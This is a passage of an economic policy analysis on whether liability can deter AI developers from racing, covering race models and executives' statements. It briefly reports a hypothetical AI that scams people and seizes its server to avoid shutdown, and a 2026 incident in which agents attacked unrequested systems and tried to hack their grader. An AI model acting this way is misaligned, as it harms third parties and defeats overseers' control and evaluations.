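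That last figure underestimates the chance of being caught, since other lawyers or other evidence might have exposed DuPont. Shapira and Zingales also cannot confirm what odds the executives had in mind. The documents contain no clear proof of a conscious decision to harm people, and they show real uncertainty about the health effects. But DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so the company knew it might face a large bill. Personal consequences were also remote. By the time the news broke, the decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

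DuPont also had political influence, though far less than a company that could defy the state. It helped shape the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which largely exempted those already in use, and later hired two former senior officials of the Environmental Protection Agency to deal with regulators. A state regulator who had signed an agreement with DuPont went to work for the consultancy the company hired to carry it out. DuPont still had to pay in the end, but its influence helped delay payment, which was worth a great deal to the company.

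An AI accident might be sudden and public, in which case the developer could not count on going undetected as DuPont could, but a delay in payment would still matter. At an interest rate of 9.8%, a payment of 500 made a little over three years after the accident is worth less than 375 when the accident happens, so the company in the running example moves fast. At 4%, the delay would have to be more than seven years. Courts can offset this by adding interest to the award, and Shapira and Zingales want them to do so more effectively. They also stress that companies can prolong the delay themselves. A developer that hopes to be out of the courts' reach within five years would have an additional reason to make a case last that long.

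### Why larger awards may not close the gap

When injurers sometimes escape liability, the standard correction is to raise the award from the harm h to h/q, where q is the chance of having to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of avoiding liability.

The correction fails when the multiplied award exceeds the company's assets, A. The company then pays the smaller of h/q and A, and pays it with probability q. Its expected payment per accident is

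q × min(h/q, A) = min(h, qA).

The company never expects to pay more than qA, however large the award. In the running example, it takes care only if qA is above 375.

| Chance of having to pay | Damages added by speed, without a multiplier | Multiplied award | Assets above which the multiplier makes the company careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 500 | 375 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 25% | 5 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
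| 10% | 2 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| 5% | 1 | 10,000 | 7,500 |

Alphabet, worth $4 trillion, could just pay the increased damages if it had a 10% chance of having to pay, but not if the chance were 5%. A developer worth $380 billion could pay the damages needed to deter it only if it thought it was almost certain to have to pay. Raising damages to offset the chance of escaping payment can therefore make a rich company judgment-proof, even though it could easily have paid for the harm.

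The simple multiplier is also poorly suited to catastrophes. It works for injurers who escape by luck, such as hit-and-run drivers, because the accidents that reach court resemble those that do not. With AI, the worst accidents may never reach court. Suppose half of all accidents cause 500 in harm and the company pays for them in full, while the other half cause 5,000 and it pays nothing. Doubling the award to 1,000 makes the company expect to pay 500 per accident, but the average harm is 2,750. To match that, the award would have to be 5,500, eleven times the loss in the case before the court. Weil's proposal for punitive damages tries to charge companies for unrealised harm of this kind.

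American courts have not adopted even the simple version, according to Weil, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that their rule conflicts with the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant was. Punitive damages may also deter poorly in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical injuries and other outcomes in states with and without punitive damages, and found no significant deterrent effect. However, those awards were unpredictable and did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's formula, so the result is stronger evidence against existing practice than against the theory.

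Even an award the company can pay may encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose two safeguards cost 3 each. The first reduces the damages the company expects to pay for ordinary accidents by 5. The second reduces the expected harm from catastrophes by 50, but no one would ever collect damages for catastrophes. The company buys only the first. Doubling the awards would make the first safeguard worth 10 to the company, but the second would still be worth nothing to it.

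Weil worries that companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases" without dealing with the catastrophic risk. A developer could train a model to stop committing the petty frauds that customers notice, without fixing whatever caused it to deceive them. The company would then face fewer lawsuits, but other people would lose a warning that the model was still dangerous. Shapira and Zingales similarly argue that heavier sanctions for pollution can strengthen a company's motive to suppress information. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

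The problem is smaller if the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. Weil imagines an AI system that scams people online to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down. Its victims could sue. The accident would be a near miss, meaning a limited accident that shows a much larger one could have happened. To avoid that lawsuit, a developer might have to fix the same fault that could lead to catastrophe. Weil wants punitive damages to depend on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

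This can work even if near misses are uncommon, as long as developers think one is likely before a catastrophe, because they act on the liability they expect. Weil concedes that companies confident of having no such warning may rationally take too much risk. But he sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare, or that companies will be able to prevent small accidents without also making catastrophes less likely. He told AXRP that he did not know how likely the different kinds of harm were, or whether some kinds of AI failure would produce no near misses.

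## A prize larger than the damages, and rivals who may take it

Premise 4 of the objection, that the prize for being first outweighs the damages, can hold even if the company's losses are uncapped and every judgment is collected in full. Suppose that in the running example speed also adds ten percentage points to the company's chance of winning a prize worth $2,000 billion. This adds $200 billion to the expected gain from speed, for a total of $215 billion. Speed adds only $20 billion to expected damages, so the company moves fast.

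### How large an award would have to be

Speed adds four percentage points to the chance of an accident, so an award would have to exceed 5,375, more than ten times the harm, to outweigh a gain of 215.

| Percentage points that speed adds to the chance of winning 2,000 | Total gain from speed | Award needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 375 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 500 |
| 1 | 35 | 875 |
| 5 | 115 | 2,875 |
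| 10 | 215 | 5,375 |

Full compensation of 500 therefore no longer deters the company once speed adds more than a quarter of a percentage point to its chance of winning. If speed adds ten percentage points, any prize above 50 is enough to make racing worthwhile.

More assets or more insurance would not help here, because the company already expects to pay for all the harm. Changing its choice would take an award of 5,375, which is far above the harm and more than Alphabet was worth in January 2026. Raising damages to match the prize therefore runs into the cap on what a company can pay. A company with assets of 1,000 never expects speed to add more than 40 to its damages, so if speed adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning, any prize above 250 makes it hurry.

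The company has some reason to take care if an accident would forfeit the prize. Suppose speed raises its chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Its expected winnings then rise by 166 instead of 200, because speed also makes it more likely to lose the prize after winning it. The award needed to deter the company falls to 4,525, still about nine times the harm.

### New value or a transfer between developers

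Liability is meant to let projects go ahead when their benefit to society exceeds the added harm. If the 200 is new value, such as cures that nobody else would have found, speed brings society 215 and adds 20 in harm. Stopping the company would then be a mistake, and liability would be working as intended if the company was willing to pay the damages and carry on.

The answer changes if speed only moves the prize from one developer to another. The company gains 200, its rivals lose 200, and society gets 15 in benefits and 20 in extra harm. Tort law does not make the company pay for its rivals' loss, because a business ordinarily can't sue a competitor just for winning. The award would have to be 5,500 to make the company count both that loss and the harm to victims.

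Most real prizes would be only partly new value. In the example, speed is good for society if more than 2.5% of the prize of 200 is new value. If the accident would cost 5,000 instead of 500, more than 92.5% would have to be new.

How much of the prize is new value to society depends on how close the rivals are. A company that finishes six months before a rival with an equivalent system gives society six extra months of use, worth about 2.5% of the system's value at an interest rate of 5%. But customers may benefit by more than they pay, so the developer's profit can also understate society's gain. The case for slowing a race is therefore strongest when several developers are nearly level and the accident they risk is very large.

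Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much racing comes from a contest over a fixed prize. In Gan's model, three labs compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe would destroy all their stakes. The labs hurry partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months if the labs race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

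Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between those two risks, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead. Liability leaves the contest in place and addresses the other cause by making each lab count more of the danger. Because the two causes multiply each other, the share credited to each depends on which is removed first. Gan averages the contest's share over both orders and gets 65% and 44%. Those averages imply that making each lab count the whole danger to the industry would, by itself, close more than 60% of the gap in the high-risk case and about 80% in the low-risk case.

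Liability could do this only if the labs expected to pay damages after a catastrophe, but in the model a catastrophe ruins them all. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

Slowing developers down can also do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is s times as fast but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. When the final prize is near, developers as a group do better by all working safely only if p is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, p must be above one third.

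Developers who copy whoever is doing best keep choosing unsafe work until the risk, p, passes 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, competition leaves them all worse off, so a rule restraining them would help. Below 33%, the same rule would lower their average payoff. The main model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race, and including it would justify restraint at lower risk.

### How rivals erode safety

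The company's chance of winning depends on how careful its rivals are as well as on its own speed, the only factor considered so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

The formal study of this pressure in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

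Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity it falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make things worse. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

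The model contains no damages, but they are easy to add. If the winner alone has to pay half the value of the prize after a disaster, the two teams' safety rises from 0.5 to 0.83 by the same calculation. Damages equal to the prize raise it to 1. In this model, rivalry alone does not stop liability from deterring unsafe racing, so long as the winner can pay and somebody can collect.

### Tan's race under a shared catastrophe

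Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025 and which Tan revised in May 2026, gives a stronger reason for pessimism. Two players race to deploy general AI. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the payoffs could equally describe two companies. Let V be the value of a system that works, I the investment it takes to deploy it, and π the probability that it is safe. Let K be what a catastrophe would cost each player (Tan calls this D), and S the share of V that goes to the player who comes second. The leader, who deploys first, expects

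(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)K − I,

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)K.

The term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)K, is the same in both lines because the follower suffers just as much if the leader's system fails. A player prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other removes the catastrophe, and leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. The race threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5. If a working system is worth 100, the leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while the follower expects −200. Both would prefer that nobody deploy, but leading is better than following by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the leader would expect −1,930 and the follower −2,000, still a difference of 70.

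Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the full harm of a war is a reason not to attack.

If there were no rival, a player would deploy only when it expected a gain, which requires V to be above

(I + (1 − π)K) / ((1 − S)π),

or 262.5 in the example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 12.5 to 262.5, the "suicide region". Players in it race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A costlier catastrophe raises the upper threshold and leaves the lower one alone, so the region grows.

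A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice. Adding the two payoffs together gives a social threshold of

(I + 2(1 − π)K) / π,

or 512.5. Even a lone developer that weighed its own losses correctly would deploy too early by this standard, because it would ignore the loss to the other player.

The race also destroys the value of waiting. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. Doubling the research time therefore raises an 80% chance of success to 96%. If the system is worth 300, the two players together lose 170 on average by deploying at 80%, but gain 198 by deploying at 96%. The extra research lowers the social threshold from 512.5 to about 94.

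A player that thinks itself safer than its rival, as the leaders of several AI companies do, has an even stronger incentive to hurry, because it sees deploying first as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Tan calls this added incentive a "saviour premium". It equals K multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success. If a player thinks its own chance is 80% and its rival's is 79%, the premium is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment and lowers the race threshold to zero. If it thinks its rival's chance is 75%, the premium is 50, and it would rush to deploy even a system that was worth nothing to it. Both players can reason this way, although at most one of them can be right. The more a player fears a catastrophe, the larger its premium.

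### Liability in the model

Liability breaks the symmetry because only the leader pays it. Let M be what the leader must pay if its system fails. When the follower gets nothing, the race threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)M) / π.

Liability of 100 adds 20 to the leader's expected costs and raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, still far below the private break-even of 262.5. Reaching the social threshold of 512.5 requires liability of 2,000, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Half of that liability accounts for the follower's loss, and the other half for the leader's own loss, which otherwise does not affect its decision because it would suffer the same loss by following.

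Counting people outside the race raises the required liability. If a catastrophe did 10,000 in harm to bystanders, the leader would have to face liability of 12,000. A player that believes it is five percentage points safer than its rival would have to face liability of 250 just to bring its threshold back up to 12.5.

Tan's claim that liability of 2K eliminates the suicide region is true only if the region ends at the social threshold. Liability of 2K does not eliminate the region as Tan first defines it, where the leader expects a loss. Liability makes deployment less profitable for the leader, so the leader's private break-even rises along with the race threshold. With liability of 2,000, the break-even is 762.5. A leader whose system was worth 600 would still deploy at an expected loss, because following would be worse. But with liability of 2K, the two players together no longer lose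 from deployment.

Tan is also inconsistent about when the leader pays. In the text, a developer posts collateral before deploying, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equation, the developer loses the money only if its system fails. The difference is large, because a certain forfeit of 400 raises the race threshold to 512.5, the same level as a 20% chance of losing 2,000. Certain forfeiture also doesn't depend on courts surviving the catastrophe. But a developer with a certificate forfeits nothing, so the effectiveness of this version depends on how well the certification tests detect unsafe systems.

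Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he treats the 2K rule as a target for smaller disasters and a reason to prefer more liability to less. He also concedes that when second place is worth nothing, forfeiting the collateral may be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". A leader whose system was worth 2,000 would deploy without hesitation even if liability were also 2,000.

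Whether that deployment is bad depends on where the value comes from. Tan's planner treats all of V as new value, so the two players together gain 1,190 from the deployment. If V were power or wealth taken from people outside the race, society would bear the risk and gain nothing. Stopping the leader would then require liability above 7,950. The 2K rule can therefore fail badly if the prize is dominance over others, even if the leader pays in full.

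Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of winning. If the follower kept 40% of the value, the race threshold would be 62.5, and if it kept about 49%, the race threshold would equal the social threshold. Tan supports windfall clauses, which would commit the winner to share its gains, for this reason.

### When a rival might also wait

Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a developer's decision assumes that if the developer waits, the rival will deploy now at the same risk. If there is some chance that nobody will deploy, waiting can help prevent the catastrophe, so its size does affect the decision.

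Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits. Waiting then exposes the developer to only r times the expected catastrophe. If the follower gets nothing, and ignoring any chance to deploy later, the developer prefers to deploy when V is above

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)K) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits | Race threshold if a catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Race threshold if it costs each player 10,000 |
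|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

Tan's result holds only in the top row. A 10% chance that the rival would hold back has the same effect as liability of 100, and that effect grows with the size of the catastrophe. Liability may therefore have a larger effect than Tan's formula suggests. If liability applies to every developer, each has more reason to expect the others to wait, which further raises its own threshold.

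The same assumption lies behind Tan's claim that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. In Tan's model, learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected does not change a developer's choice, but it would if the developer thought its rival might be frightened too.

The risk might also not be equal, because safety improves with time in Tan's model, so a rival that deploys later will have a safer system. If one developer's waiting delayed the first deployment enough to raise the chance of success from 80% to 85%, the race threshold would be 75 instead of 12.5, even if its rival was certain to deploy.

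Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show what follows when both sides can still choose restraint. Two countries each decide whether to develop general AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to finish first. If either does, both suffer a shared loss. Let w be the careful country's chance of beating one that accelerates, which is below one half. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does if

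(0.5 − w) × (first prize − second prize) > shared loss.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. If the shared loss is larger than the left-hand side, the race becomes a coordination game, where each side does best by matching the other. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing and w is 30%, the left-hand side is 20.

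| Shared loss | Country's choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | Careful | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 40 | 20 |

With a shared loss of 30, two careful countries have no reason to accelerate. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whether the shared loss is 10 or 30, because the careful country suffers that loss anyway, so it cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Racing is the best response to a racing rival in both models, but only Tan's starts from the assumption that the rival is already racing. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one.

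The RAND model also suggests that damages too small to stop a race already under way might still help two careful companies stay careful. If we treat the model's two countries as companies with a shared loss of 10, and a company that accelerates and wins must pay damages, an expected payment of just over 14 is enough to make mutual care stable, because neither company then gains by accelerating alone. The expected payment must exceed 40 to make care the better choice against a rival that accelerates.

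The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the argument in its simplest form. If neither side builds the system, nothing happens, so a side considering building it alone must weigh the full risk of losing control against the gain from winning. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint is stable when the chance of losing control is above 10%.

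Restraint also has to last, and companies can change course at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are both stable. At high levels, restraint remains stable but racing does not.

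In this model, contrary to Tan's result, a greater shared danger restrains the firms because each can slow down and see how the other responds. They slow down only to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society, as liability is meant to make them do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems for a time, since one could build a large lead before the other noticed.

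An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), looks more closely at monitoring and trust. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending them. The firm would rather stop if its rival will stop too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. Both also continue until then, whatever else they expect, if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop.

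Developers currently have little assurance of this kind. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A developer that slowed down would have no promise that its rivals would do the same.

Developers who have fallen behind may be the hardest to persuade to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states for which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think losing control would be harmful enough. If they expect less harm and are nearly level, both race. But when one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, because the one behind sees a chance to overtake.

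*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with a simple game. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The player who had gone furthest by the end won a prize, but only players who won or tied for first risked a setback. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, though this finding is exploratory and the stakes were far smaller than a company's survival.

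## What AI leaders say about winning and losing

Premise 5 of the objection is that developers believe the prize outweighs the damages and act on this belief. Nobody can observe such beliefs directly, so most of the evidence is what leaders have told investors, governments, the public and one another. Some leaders fear falling behind, and some hope to dominate a market. Others think a less responsible company or a hostile country would win if they held back. The motive matters because damages can offset the hope of profit more easily than they can offset the belief that a rival's victory would be a disaster.

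### Fear of falling behind

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, according to Molla's *Zuckerberg*. He added that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Windows Central reports that he meant the risk that Meta would build too slowly, another company would reach superintelligence first, and Meta would be "out of position" on the most important technology.

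Meta can act on this fear because it has a profitable business and one person in charge, whose beliefs about the race come close to being company policy. In a July 2025 post that Reece (2025) reproduces, Zuckerberg promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power and wrote that "we have the capital from our business to do this". Reece says Zuckerberg can move so quickly because "he runs the whole show".

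Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a milder version of the argument on an earnings call in July 2024, telling investors that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. He added that Google could put any surplus infrastructure to other uses, so he was not proposing to risk the company.

A much stronger remark is attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page, who supposedly said he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Someone who meant this literally would be almost impossible to deter with damages, since a court can do nothing worse to a company's finances than bankrupt it. But the remark is second-hand. The investor Gavin Baker attributed it to Page on a podcast in 2024, and reposts such as Ground News' *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution* present it as Page's own statement without a source.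 This evidence is too weak to support a conclusion about how Google makes decisions.

### Hopes of dominating the market

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made perhaps the largest claim about the prize. At a public interview in San Francisco in May 2019, he said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach from Earth. He was explaining why OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and said that no single group of investors should have that much. He therefore thought that the prize could be almost unlimited, but also that the winner should share it. OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

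Anthropic came closer to a pure winner-take-all expectation in a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. This prediction also gave investors a good reason to invest early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now describes a closer contest, writing that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

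Investors still hear about enormous prizes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. A total addressable market is the revenue a company could in principle compete for. Several companies could share it, so the figure is better evidence of the size of the prize than of whether one winner would take it.

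### "Better us than someone worse"

Private emails are better evidence of motive than a sales pitch, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many such emails public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and in the suit he accuses its leaders of betraying that purpose. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if someone was going to develop it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

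Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. As the trial opened on April 28, 2026, he accused Page of loving robots as much as people and said Page had called him a "speciesist", according to Fortune's *Larry Page* coverage. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and in the lawsuit it helped him look like the person who had cared about safety from the start.

The founders soon applied the same reasoning to each other. In September 2017, they were negotiating over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But they objected that Musk's own terms would let him become a dictator. Each side wanted to be first, or at least in control, because it trusted itself more than the others.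 Tan's "saviour premium" is a formal version of this incentive.

By December 2018, Musk was also afraid of falling behind. He told OpenAI's leaders that it had no chance of mattering next to Google without billions of dollars a year. A developer that starts out as a safer alternative must keep up with the leader to remain an alternative, so the wish to offer one can make it rush as much as a desire for profit would.

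One advantage of these emails is that their writers were not addressing the public. But the parties chose which ones to put before a court, and the exchanges concern money and control. In the passages above, no one discusses what OpenAI would owe if its technology injured someone, which is unsurprising because it was a small research group with no product.

Musk later gave a more fatalistic reason for building AI. At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, he said that the technology was coming whether or not he worked on it, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Someone who thinks this way may see little point in holding back to prevent a catastrophe. Damages could still influence him, because only the developer that causes the harm has to pay. Even if Musk believed a disaster was inevitable, he might prefer that another developer be liable for it.

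Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, makes the same charge against Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible developer and was therefore racing to be first. Coxon had first-hand knowledge of the company, but he was also explaining why he had left.

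### Winning for the country

When AI leaders address governments, they often speak of national power instead of profit. In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in the technology. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could influence many millions of users. At that point he still thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, since authoritarian countries would carry on.

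American politicians were already describing AI development as a race. In July 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the United States had started the AI race and was going to win it. Company leaders who use this language are partly lobbying, since they often want something from the government, such as limits on chip exports to China, fewer rules or protection from lawsuits.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's account of what a Chinese lead would do "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would need to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in AI models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the country that built it might not still control it.

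The effect of liability depends more on whether a developer believes the argument that the US must beat China than on whether the argument is true. A developer that sincerely believes a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe counts that loss among the risks of moving slowly, so the damages needed to slow it down have little to do with its profits. A developer that uses the argument only to win favours from Washington may respond to damages like any other company.

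### The turn of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

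The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He treated the incident as a near miss. Ordinary compensation would have been trivial, so the cost of a lawsuit can hardly explain his reaction. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will slow a race only if it leads to new rules, and Amodei mostly asked for new rules.

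Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two depend on rivals and governments, which suggests Amodei thought Anthropic could not safely slow down much on its own.

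Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their positions and those of other executives.

| Leader | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be, and the safety gained is "well worth this cost" |
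| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right"; had earlier suggested that rivals test each other's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct but the details need work; favours a standards body that the industry would probably fund |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, but a handful of companies must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own safe pace |
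| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough and no new laws are needed |

Altman departed furthest from race logic when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also told an interviewer that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

The agreement could itself make restraint easier. Racing is most attractive to a developer that is sure its rivals will race anyway, and three rivals had now said publicly that they would rather not. But such statements may predict little about what developers will do. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same year he founded xAI to develop such models.

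Sceptics also saw a political motive. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, with Congress alarmed and elections less than two months away. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the call would prove to be a bid for rules that favoured them or an election trick.

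Altman called Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. But admitting evaluators does not by itself delay a model, so the promise is weaker evidence of restraint than a postponed release would be.

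Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and, unusually, gave liability as a reason. He wrote that AI companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so they have an incentive to move at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) also reports that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first.

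This is the most direct statement by an AI leader against premise 5, and Zuckerberg made it despite having worried more about spending too little than about wasting $200 billion. It also served his interests, because pointing to existing liability helps a company argue against new restrictions. He did not say that fear of lawsuits had caused the Muse delay, and he had not scaled back his ambitions. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) describes an essay from a month earlier in which he defended Meta's huge spending on infrastructure and argued that everyone should have access to superintelligence.

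### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pace the most advanced development. But he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also points to AI's benefits and says he believes companies can build it safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

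According to the earlier essay, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. A company that accepts this limit can trade some speed for safety, but will resume racing when the lead runs out. Higher damages for American developers would not extend the lead, although they could affect how those developers use it.

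Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good practices that competitors then copy to attract staff and customers. He denies that Anthropic is simply trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, but that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is unconvinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which pushes others to run both races. Setting an example on safety doesn't justify pushing others to race if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

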